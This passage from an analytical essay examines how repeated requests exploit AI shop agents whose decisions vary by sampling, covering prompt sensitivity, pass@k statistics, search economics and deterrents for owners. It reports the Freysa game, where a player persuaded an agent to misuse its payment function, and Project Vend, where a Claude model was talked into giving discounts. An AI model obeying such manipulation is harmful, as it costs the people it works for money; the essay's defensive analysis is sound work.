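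*Brittlebench* is the strongest evidence on the other side. Romanou and colleagues asked for a single answer letter, which makes a correct answer in the wrong form less likely, and every model's performance still dropped.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the answer format, while the largest losses for the commercial models in *Brittlebench* came from typos and spacing. With paraphrasing alone, Claude Opus 4.5's score barely changed, as Hua and colleagues would expect, but GPT-5's fell by nearly six points. Both teams used GPT-4o to write paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that machine-written paraphrases may be easier for models because the language is more standard, so a customer's own rewordings could have larger effects.

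The older data also support a middle position, that a better scoring method can remove much of the effect of formatting but not all of it. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of small layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points when they scored answers by matching the beginning, but only 11% did when they ranked the probabilities of the valid answers.

Judges based on language models may also be sensitive to their prompts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduced a benchmark for measuring this sensitivity.

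In Hua and colleagues' study, human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers to 73% of the questions were either all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues present as reassuring. The same figure is the study's most useful one for resampling, because it means that at least one template changed the outcome on the other 27%, even though the models used greedy decoding. Average accuracy hardly changed because gains and losses mostly canceled out. Some of the changed outcomes may come from annotator errors or near ties on hard questions, although an exploiter can still take advantage of near ties.

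In the shop, the customer gets $50 if the agent calls the refund tool, however the agent words its reply. Scoring errors could still matter if the shop's software searches the agent's text for a word such as "approved". The software could then misread an unusually worded refusal as an approval, and an error that would distort the score in a benchmark would cost the shop money.

### Where rewording becomes persuasion

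Only some changes to a request count as effective randomness. Romanou and colleagues treat a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. That standard works for a science question, whose answer doesn't depend on who asks or how upset they are, but it is too loose for a refund request, where an invented persona or an emotional appeal may be an attempt to influence the decision. Their category of added personas and emotional phrases would mostly count as persuasion in the shop.

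*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter standard for research. Different versions of a prompt must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. A similar rule for offers would keep the facts, reasons and terms the same. Changing "I'd like a refund for this order" to "Please refund this order" only rewords the request. Adding that a manager approved it makes a new claim, and threatening a bad review adds pressure.

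Added content can have large effects. In the games that Lorè and colleagues studied, one-sentence, non-binding messages before each round reduced how often the models switched choices from 63.8% to 18.9%. In the mock store, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A badge counts as persuasion because it makes a claim about the product, even though it takes up less space than many layout changes.

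Rewritten product descriptions are harder to classify. A rewrite can keep every fact and still change which ones it emphasizes, so it is partly a paraphrase and partly an argument. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite descriptions to appeal to shopping agents, with instructions not to invent features. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Only a quarter of the rewrites had a statistically significant effect, but the largest gain was 23.6 points.

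An agent should give the same answer to two requests that differ only in wording, just as it should put the same price on a bet however someone describes it. A customer who adds a missing receipt, however, may deserve a different answer. Owners can train a model toward this consistency, or store its decisions under the order number so that rewording a request doesn't produce a new decision.

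## How the chance of a favorable answer grows with the number of attempts

The more times a customer asks, the more likely they are to succeed at least once, whether they repeat the same words or change them. How fast that chance grows depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and on how much p varies between types of request.

### A single request with a fixed p

Suppose each fresh session is an independent draw in which the agent grants the refund with probability p. The agent refuses with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so it refuses N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. The customer fails only if every attempt fails, and therefore succeeds at least once with probability

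1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 2%, this gives the 64% chance after 50 attempts mentioned earlier, and 87% after 100.

Suppose a customer needs E attempts on average to succeed. They always make a first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they need E more on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p, or 50 attempts for the refund agent. Half of all customers would succeed within 35 attempts, but a few would need more than 200, which raises the average.

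When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so the customer's chance of a favorable answer depends almost entirely on the product Np. It is about 63% when Np = 1 and 95% when Np = 3. If the owner cuts p to a tenth, the customer needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which helps the owner only if attempts take the customer time, effort or money. The formula covers yes-or-no answers. If the agent quotes prices, the customer keeps the best of several quotes, and the gain depends on how widely the quotes vary.

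The same arithmetic shows how much testing an owner needs. To keep a customer with 50 attempts below a 5% chance of success, the chance of success on each attempt, p, has to be about 0.1% or less. An owner who wants 95% confidence that p is that low has to see about 2,900 refusals in a row, nearly sixty times the number of attempts the customer makes.

### The same average with a different curve

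A shop receives many types of forbidden request, such as late returns, used goods and orders without a receipt, and the agent may handle some better than others. Suppose p is 20% for a tenth of the types and zero for the rest. The average is still 2%. After N attempts at each type, though, customers have succeeded with 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^N) of the types. This share reaches about 9% after ten attempts and levels off at 10%, because the agent never accepts the other types.

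*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which analyzes repeated security tests, gives the general rule that replacing a p that varies across cases with its average overstates how many cases will succeed after repeated attempts. A high p on one type of case can't make up for a low p on another, because extra attempts on a type that has already worked add nothing. The paper also distinguishes a true ceiling, which requires some cases with p exactly zero, from very small values of p that put success out of reach for a given budget. A payment system that blocks late refunds creates a true ceiling, while an agent that samples its refusals may only appear to have one, because its p may be very small rather than zero.

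When p varies by type, the customer can also learn from refusals. If p is 2% for every type, the chance on the fiftieth attempt is still 2% after 49 refusals. In the mixed case, each refusal makes it more likely that the customer has one of the types that never work, so after ten refusals the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen from 2% to about 0.24%.

### Why the average can follow a power law

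In practice, p probably varies more smoothly than this. Statisticians often describe a varying probability with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its average is α/(α + β), and with a smaller α, more of the types have p close to 0.

The share of types on which customers have not yet succeeded after N attempts, S(N), is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N, so the integral has the same form as before. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, the result is

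S(N) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α). The share still unsuccessful therefore falls roughly as a power of N. With α = 1 and β = 49, the average p is again 2% and the formula simplifies to 49/(49 + N).

The table compares four agents with an average p of 2%. It shows the share of request types on which customers would have succeeded at least once.

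| Attempts per type | p = 2% for every type | p = 20% for a tenth of types, otherwise 0% | Beta, α = 1, β = 49 | Beta, α = 0.5, β = 24.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 17% | 16% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 67% | 56% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 95% | 85% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 99.5% | 95% |

The four agents look identical to an owner who tests each type once, and three of them still look similar after ten attempts.

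For any single type, the chance that every attempt so far has failed falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over types falls more slowly because the easy types succeed early and the hard ones remain. After N attempts, most of the remaining types have a success chance per attempt, p, below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such types is roughly proportional to N^(−α). With α = 1 and β = 49, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after N refusals is 1/(50 + N), which starts at 2% and drops to 1% after 50 refusals and 0.2% after 450.

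*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same kind of curve for any distribution that behaves like a power of p near zero, not only the Beta distribution. If every type instead had a p above some positive minimum, the average would eventually fall exponentially too.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) compares how many attempts it takes to halve the failure rate on the two kinds of curve. On an exponential curve, each halving takes a fixed number of extra attempts, about 34 when p is 2%. On a power-law curve, each halving multiplies the total number of attempts by 2^(1/α), so the total doubles when α = 1 and quadruples when α = 0.5.

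### At least one success or all successes

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k and pass^k is q^k. An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers run a task n times, count the successes, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that include at least one success. If an owner runs the forbidden request 50 times and the agent grants it once, a random group of ten runs has a 20% chance of including that success. The estimated pass@10, the customer's chance of getting the request granted at least once in ten attempts, is therefore 20%. This method requires at least k runs.

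Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. A seller can't discard the session in which the agent gave away $50, so it should look at pass^k. If success means refusing a forbidden refund, the refund agent succeeds in 98% of sessions, but its pass^50 is only 36% and its pass^100 is 13%. The customer therefore has a 64% chance of getting the refund at least once in 50 sessions and an 87% chance in 100. A seller comparing agents should ask for pass^k on forbidden requests, with k at least as large as the number of sessions a determined customer might open.

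Comparing the two measures also shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the business-workflow tests described earlier, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in twenty runs on about 94% of tasks, and in all twenty runs on about 18%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the first figure would imply a success rate of about 13% per run, and the model would almost never have succeeded twenty times in a row. Some tasks must therefore have been far easier for it than others. The types of request that a shop's agent handles may well vary as much.

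### Repeated sampling in experiments

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts help models solve mathematics and programming problems. They sampled up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and recorded coverage (the average pass@k), which is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The models are now several generations old, but the study remains useful because few others have sampled each problem so many times.

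Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

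Some curves stayed at zero. All the Pythia models failed every competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts each. Their chance of success per attempt, p, may have been exactly zero or just too small to produce a success, and the results don't show which.

Developers often can't use all of this gain, because they have to work out which answer is correct. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues picked the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. The refund customer can easily tell which answer is favorable, so their chance of success follows the coverage curve.

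Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves roughly fit the formula c = exp(ak^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, the logarithm of coverage follows a power law in k. When coverage is close to 100%, the negative of that logarithm is almost equal to the share of unsolved problems, so the formula describes the same slow decline in that share as the Beta example. The curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs clearly did not fit.

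Independent attempts at one problem should produce an exponential, so Schaeffer and colleagues asked why a power law appears. They plotted the Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems separately and found that each problem followed an exponential and only the average followed a power law. They then proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). In repeated-sampling tests of safety refusals, success rates also rise with more attempts, often roughly as a power law, although Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed.

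A shop's requests may not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks often do because their designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. A shop's forbidden requests depend on what its customers ask for and what its policy prohibits. They might include a few types that the agent often gets wrong and many that it never gets wrong, in which case the results would look more like the curve that levels off at 10%.

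### Predicting many attempts from a few

An agent's owner would like to run each type of request a few dozen times and predict a customer's chance of success in a thousand attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual method, fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes, often predicts badly. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%. The method has two problems: the points on the line all come from the same runs, so their errors are correlated, and a power law may only emerge at values of k beyond the data.

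Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. They also give the next test run to the problem with the fewest successes, since the hard problems determine what happens at large k. On data with 10,000 real attempts per problem, their predictions were more accurate than those of the older methods. An owner could do the same by running most tests on types of request that the agent has not yet granted.

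But a good fit to a small test does not prove the prediction is right. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n runs per task generally can't determine pass@k for k larger than n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. In one example, two sets of tasks produce exactly the same distribution of successes in 64 runs. At larger k, the failure rate on one set falls as a power law, while the rate on the other eventually falls exponentially.

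They also calculated how much this matters for Brown and colleagues' data. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, even with perfect knowledge of the results of 16 runs per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.09% to 16.8%. The estimate from the full data was 6.7%. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to 6.6–6.8%. In this case, running each problem more often helped far more than adding problems would have.

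Singh and Singh tested Beta forecasts on the same data. In three of four cases, the forecast somewhat overestimated how many problems would remain unsolved. In the fourth, a set of grade-school math problems, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the actual figure was about 0.2%. Nearly all of these problems were easy, and the smooth Beta curve did not capture the one outlier, solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, that accounted for almost all the remaining failures.

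Singh and Singh give a cruder bound that doesn't depend on any assumed distribution. Let q be the share of request types that the agent never grants in n attempts. After a larger number of attempts k, the share still not granted lies between q^(k/n) and q. For example, if 90% of types are not granted in 50 attempts, between 35% and 90% will not be granted in 500. The share is 35% if every type has the same p, and 90% if the types not granted in the first 50 attempts all have p = 0. An owner who tests only a sample of types has to widen this range to allow for sampling error.

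### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Customers also vary their wording, and an owner can't test every version. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate, from a much smaller sample, how likely the most dangerous of many requests is to produce an unwanted behavior. The method estimates this probability, which plays the same role as p, for each request in the sample. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the maximum in a larger set.

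The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It plots each of the ten highest scores in the sample against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, then fits a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the far end of many distributions is close to a straight line on such a plot. An owner who has tested 1,000 wordings can extend the line to estimate the highest p among 100,000.

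Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to three orders of magnitude larger than the sample. In one group of tests, when they used a sample of 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all sample sizes in that group. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

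Those tests mostly used the probability of one specific output, which a developer can read directly from the model. In a smaller test closer to the shop's situation, Jones and colleagues estimated each probability by drawing at least 100 answers and counting. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in three-quarters of cases the method correctly predicted whether the maximum would exceed 50%. But drawing 100 answers to each of 1,000 wordings takes 100,000 runs, which may be slow and expensive if the agent has to look up orders in each one.

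The forecasts also depend on future requests resembling the sample. A customer who notices which wordings almost work, or reads about one online, no longer chooses wordings at random. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast while the model is in use, so that it reflects the requests people send. A shop could do this by rerunning some of each day's refused requests many times in a copy of the system that can't issue refunds.

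## What attempts cost and when the exploiter stops

A customer who can always ask again has to decide whether one more attempt is worth its cost. For a yes-or-no request, this depends on the gain if the agent says yes (g), the cost of an attempt (c) and the chance that it succeeds (p). If the agent quotes prices instead, the customer also has to decide how good a quote to accept.

### When another attempt pays

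One attempt brings in pg on average and costs c. It pays when pg is greater than c, or

p > c/g

For a $50 refund and attempts that cost two cents each, the threshold is 0.02/50 = 0.04%, or one grant in 2,500 sessions. The refund agent's 2% grant rate is fifty times higher. An owner would need to see about 7,500 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that p is below the threshold. For a $500 order, the threshold falls to 0.004%.

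If p is known and stays the same after every refusal, the next attempt is always worth as much as the first, whatever the customer has already spent. A customer who finds it worthwhile to start should therefore continue until the agent grants the refund. This takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected profit is

g − c/p = $50 − $0.02/0.02 = $49

A customer who gives up after fifty sessions has an expected profit of only about $31, because they leave with nothing 36% of the time.

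At temperature 0.5, the refund agent's p is barely above the threshold, so the customer would need about 2,400 attempts on average, costing $48, to win $50.

A customer who doesn't know p has to decide when to stop based on the refusals so far. Suppose p is 20% for a tenth of request types and zero for the rest. After 18 refusals, which cost 36 cents in total, the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops below 0.04%, and the customer should stop. If p instead follows the Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 49, the customer should continue for up to 2,450 attempts, by which point customers would have succeeded with 98% of request types.

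A customer may also have several requests to choose from. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies a searcher who can open boxes with unknown prizes, pays a fee for each box, and keeps only the best prize. Weitzman proved that the searcher should score each box, open them in descending order of score, and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the score of every unopened box. For a box with fee c that contains a prize R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the score is R − c/p, the same expression as the customer's expected profit.

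This ranking favors ambitious requests. Suppose each attempt costs two cents, the agent grants a full $50 refund in 2% of sessions and a $25 credit in 10%, and the customer can have only one of them. An attempt at the credit brings in more on average ($2.50 against $1), but its score is $24.80, compared with $49 for the full refund, so the customer should keep asking for the full refund and ignore the credit.

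### Which quote to accept

Suppose the shop's agent quotes a price whenever a customer asks about an item, and the quotes vary at random. A customer who already has a quote of z saves z − Q if the next quote, Q, is lower, and nothing if it is higher. The average saving from one more quote is E[max(z − Q, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. The saving shrinks as z falls, so there is one price at which it exactly equals the cost of asking:

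E[max(z − Q, 0)] = c

This z is the customer's reservation price. They should buy at any quote of z or less and otherwise ask again. McCall's *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970) derived the corresponding rule for a worker who receives random wage offers and pays to wait for each one. The worker accepts the first offer above a critical wage, at which the cost of another offer equals the expected improvement.

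If every price between $90 and $110 is equally likely, each dollar of that range has a probability of 1/20. The average saving is then

∫ from 90 to z of (z − q)/20 dq = (z − 90)²/40

Setting this equal to c gives z = 90 + √(40c). The chance that a quote is low enough is (z − 90)/20, and the expected number of quotes is one divided by that chance.

| Cost per quote | Reservation price | Expected number of quotes | Average price paid | Price plus cost of asking |
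|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $92 | 10 | $91 | $92 |
| $1.60 | $98 | 2.5 | $94 | $98 |
| $10 | $110 | 1 | $100 | $110 |

The last column always equals the reservation price, because z is also the total that a customer who follows the rule expects to pay.

An honest customer who takes the first quote pays $100 on average, so the shop loses $9 per sale to a customer who can get each quote for ten cents. Raising the cost of a quote sixteenfold, to $1.60, cuts the number of quotes by three-quarters but only reduces the loss to $6. The loss doesn't disappear until a quote costs $10. Each added cent raises z by less than the one before, because z rises with the square root of c. *13.5 Search*, a chapter in an open textbook, shows that the customer's expected total also rises more and more slowly with c for other price distributions.

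Making quotes expire quickly wouldn't help the shop, because a customer who turned down $95 once would turn it down again. Weitzman notes that when a searcher has an unlimited supply of identical options, being able to return to an earlier one makes no difference.

Quotes above z don't affect the customer's strategy either, because the customer rejects them all. If the shop lowered every quote above $105 to $105, a customer who pays ten cents per attempt would still wait for a quote of $92 or less. A minimum price of $95, enforced by software outside the model, would raise the reservation price to about $95.39 and cut the shop's loss from $9 to about $5. The shop could also widen the margin on every quote, but honest customers would pay that too.

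### Raising the cost of an attempt

A customer with a 2% chance of getting the $50 refund has no reason to ask once an attempt costs $1 or more. A shop can deter repeated requests with a fee, a delay, an identity check, a limit on attempts, or a risk of being caught. These measures also affect honest customers, who may ask twice because the agent refused a valid claim.

A fee per attempt can separate honest customers from exploiters, because honest requests succeed more often. If the agent grants valid claims 90% of the time, an attempt at a $50 refund is worth $45 to an honest customer and $1 to the exploiter. Any fee between those amounts would deter only the exploiter. But an honest customer would still be paying for the shop's mistake, and might give up on a small claim. Similarly, in McCall's model, workers whose search costs are too high don't look for a job at all, which he uses to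 explain why some people drop out of the labor market.

A deposit that the shop returns when it grants the request is gentler on honest customers. With a $1 deposit, the exploiter loses an average of $49 on refusals before the first grant, which exactly cancels the expected profit. An honest customer with a 90% chance loses about 11 cents on average. But the right deposit depends on the size of the order and on p, which the shop may not know.

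Delay reduces the value of a search in Weitzman's model because a later reward is worth less. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting a day for each answer would lower the exploiter's expected profit only from $49 to about $48.40. A delay matters much more if there is a deadline. With one attempt a day and a 30-day return window, the exploiter has thirty attempts and a 45% chance of success. The delay has to apply to the order, since otherwise the exploiter could open thirty sessions at once. Delays and puzzles also hinder people more than they hinder software, so an honest person may give up sooner than an exploiter with a script.

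A limit on attempts depends on recognizing the customer or the order. A refund request has an order number, but someone asking for a price quote can return under a new name. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) similarly concludes that, under its assumptions, services based on language models can't tell retries from ordinary requests without an independent way to link identities or a real cost for each attempt. An identity check can provide both if a new verified identity costs more than an attempt is worth. Honest customers can ask again under the same identity, but they give up some privacy, and people without the required documents may be unable to ask at all.

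Weitzman also allows for a chance that opening a box ends the search and wipes out the reward, which is a reasonable model of getting caught. If the shop has a chance d of noticing the exploiter on each attempt and then refuses them for good, the expected profit is

((1 − d)pg − c) / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − p))

With d at 2%, this comes to about $24, half the original profit. Asking is still profitable, because the exploiter loses only the chance to continue. If the shop also closes an account worth $50 to them, each attempt has an expected cost of $1.02, including the two cents to make it, which exceeds the expected gain of 98 cents. The same penalty would be harsh on an honest customer whom the shop mistook for an exploiter.

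The following table applies each measure separately to the $50 refund. It assumes that the exploiter can't evade the measure.

| Measure | Exploiter's expected profit | Honest customer who asks twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49 | Unaffected |
| $0.50 fee per attempt | $24 | Pays $1 |
| $1 deposit, returned with a grant | $0 | Loses $1 if the first request fails and the second succeeds |
| One attempt a day for 30 days | $22 | Waits a day |
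| Three attempts per order | $2.88 | Unaffected |
| New identity costing $1 for every attempt | $0 (does not ask) | Proves identity once |
| 2% chance of exclusion per attempt | $24 | Has a 4% chance of exclusion if equally likely to be flagged |

In this example, a limit of three attempts works well because honest customers rarely need more than two. The limit only helps when p is low. If the agent grants the refund in most sessions, an exploiter will usually get it within three attempts.

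### Losses in real and staged shops

In November 2024, a public game called Freysa charged people for each attempt to persuade an AI agent to hand over a pool of cryptocurrency. The agent had instructions never to release it. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a maximum of $4,500. The prize pool received 70% of the fees. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one player won $47,316.

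Both the fee for an attempt and the prize rose with every submission, as Card pointed out in a commentary on the game. The pool started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's code page. The first message cost $10, so it needed at least a 0.33% chance of success to be worth sending. By the end, the fee had reached $444.36, as Willison reported in *0xfreysa/agent*, a post on his blog. The threshold had risen to about 0.94% because the fee had grown faster than the prize. At the published rate of increase, all 482 fees add up to about $53,000, which is more than the winner received.

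The fees made repeated attempts expensive. Fifty messages at the final price would have cost more than $22,000, and players sent an average of only 2.5 messages each. For a later round, The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reported a maximum fee of only $20 and a prize of $12,920, which puts the break-even chance of winning at about 0.15% per message.

The winner of the first round persuaded the agent that its function for approving payments was meant for incoming money, then offered to contribute $100. The agent called the function and paid out the pool. Willison describes the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. Prompt injection means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions.

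The attempts also don't appear to have been fresh sessions. Starlog's *Freysa*, another summary of the project's documentation, reports that the agent's context included at least ten earlier user messages. Earlier failures could have made a later message more or less likely to succeed. The winning message may still have succeeded partly by chance, but one success can't show how often it would have worked over repeated draws.

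A fee on live attempts also doesn't apply to practice on a copy of the agent. Willison notes that the system's prompt and source code were open to anyone. A player could have tested messages on a private copy with a similar model and paid the game's fee only to send the most promising one. A shop that charges for attempts has the same problem if a customer can reproduce its agent closely enough.

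In Project Vend, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. It too lost money when employees talked it into giving them discounts and even free items.

### How much negotiated outcomes vary

Negotiation benchmarks give some idea of how often an agent accepts a bad deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the results of 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of a supply contract, between nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the most capable.

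If 19.2% were the chance that one particular agent accepted a loss on each attempt, an exploiter would need about five attempts on average. At 0.6%, they would need about 167. These figures are rough, because Liang and Xu's percentages combine different models and bargaining conditions and count losses on either side. Some agents might accept a certain bad contract every time and others never. The 0.0% result doesn't establish that the rate is zero, because a true rate of 0.04%, the threshold in the refund example, would also round to 0.0%. Liang and Xu recommend that software check whether contracts made by the weaker models are profitable, which would block a loss-making deal however many times the other side tried.

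When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 40% of the gains from trade with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. An exploiter can use these differences to choose which shop to approach, but they don't measure how much one agent's terms vary between sessions.

The same caution applies to *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 agents on the same 1,800 simulated negotiations. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much of the available profit they captured. The researchers used a simulated counterpart with known rules because, when two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the tested agent or from variation in the other model.

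*E-Commerce Bench* addresses the same concern about its suppliers. It gives two reasons for not letting a language model set their prices: sampling would change the prices from run to run, and a persuasive buyer could talk a supplier below its minimum. Instead, a bargaining program makes the decisions, and the language model only puts them into words. If the wording misstates a price, the software refuses to complete the sale. The same sequence of buyer actions always gets the same prices and decisions, so replaying it cannot produce a better deal.

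Results still varied considerably between runs. In each run, a model started afresh and managed the business for five simulated years. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some runs but not in others. Customer demand followed fixed rules, so much of this variation probably came from the models' own choices, although the suppliers' wording and advertised delivery times could also change.

In the simulation, a message takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day, whether it goes to one supplier or ten, so a buyer saves time by asking several at once. A buyer can also reopen negotiations with the same supplier, whose minimum price stays the same, and use the best earlier price as a target. Across 8,647 repeat purchases, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down over the year.

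Current models may be poor at this kind of search more generally. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models sold an item to several buyers in separate private conversations, with a limited number of messages. Even leading models tended to focus on the highest early bid instead of checking whether another buyer would pay more. Training that rewarded profit made a model search more widely. An exploiter who left the whole search to a model without this training might stop too early, but could avoid this with a few lines of code that apply the reservation price.

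No study seems to have measured how much money someone can make by replaying an offer to an AI agent. The closest evidence is a security study, *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which replayed inputs only from selected successful attacks, using the same model in fresh sessions. The inputs worked again in 125 of 186 trials, but the study recorded security failures rather than profits. To measure the profit from resampling, researchers would have to put an ordinary offer to the same agent in many fresh sessions, then compare the rate of favorable answers with c/g.

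## Dutch books and money pumps against agents that choose at random

Economists can test exactly whether an agent's choice probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit together consistently. An agent that passes every such test can still lose money to an exploiter who retries, because coherence concerns how often the agent makes each choice, while the exploiter needs only one draw in which the agent accepts a bad deal.

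### De Finetti's theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied an agent that names a price for each of several bets and will either buy or sell at that price. Suppose bet x has the price P(x) and pays Q_i(x) if state i of the world occurs. A trader chooses a stake f(x) for each bet, which is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. In state i, the trader gains

Σ_x f(x) × [Q_i(x) − P(x)]

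Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, states de Finetti's theorem as a choice between two possibilities. Either some set of stakes gives the trader a gain in every state, or there are probabilities m_i for the states under which every price equals the bet's average payout:

P(x) = Σ_i m_i × Q_i(x)

Prices that follow the laws of probability are therefore exactly the prices that don't allow a Dutch book. The agent that is 51% confident in a statement and 51% confident in its opposite is open to a Dutch book, because no probabilities give both bets an average payout of 51 cents.

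### Bets on choices

The same theorem applies to choices if each possible ranking of the options counts as a state. Three options, a, b and c, have six possible rankings without ties. An agent that chooses a over b 80% of the time in effect sets a price of 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the agent's ranking puts a above b.

In a random utility model, the agent draws a ranking from a fixed probability distribution each time it chooses, then takes the highest-ranked option on offer. The price of each ticket then equals the total probability of the rankings on which it pays, so the prices are coherent, meaning that no set of tickets guarantees a loss. Conversely, if the prices are coherent, de Finetti's theorem implies that some probability distribution over rankings reproduces every price, and that distribution is a random utility model. Economists had extended this equivalence to infinite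 sets of options by the 1990s.

The economists Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter had earlier expressed the condition as an axiom about finite lists of choices, such as "a from a and b" and "b from b and c", with repeats allowed. For any such list, the probabilities with which the agent makes those choices must add up to no more than the largest number of choices on the list that a single ranking could produce.

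Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves in one paragraph that choice probabilities fit a random utility model exactly when they satisfy this axiom for every list. If they fit such a model, each total is an average over rankings, so it can't exceed the largest total that a single ranking gives. For the other direction, the proof treats the choice probabilities as the coordinates of a point. Each ranking is a point whose coordinates are all zeros and ones. The random utility models are the weighted averages of those points, and together they form a solid with flat faces. Any point outside the solid is on the wrong side of at least one face, and that face corresponds to a list for which the choice probabilities violate the axiom.

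Suppose an agent chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 80% of the time. At the agent's own prices, the three $1 tickets on these choices cost 80 cents each, or $2.40 in total. A ranking can agree with at most two of the choices, because all three together would rank a above itself. If the agent buys the tickets, it collects at most $2 and loses at least 40 cents.

For choices between pairs, with up to five options overall, the only conditions an owner has to check are the triangle inequalities. They require that for any three options, taken in either direction around the loop,

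P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

Five options form ten pairs and give twenty inequalities, which fit easily in a spreadsheet. Stoye notes that deriving the full list of conditions for larger problems generally takes too much computation.

An exploiter could not trade these tickets, because they all pay according to one ranking, and an agent that decides each pair in a fresh session never reveals a single ranking of all three options. If the tickets instead paid according to the agent's choices in three independent sessions, each would pay 80 cents on average, which is its price, and all three would pay out 51% of the time. The Dutch book shows that no random utility model explains the choices, but an exploiter would need actual trades to make money from the agent.

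### How much incoherence costs

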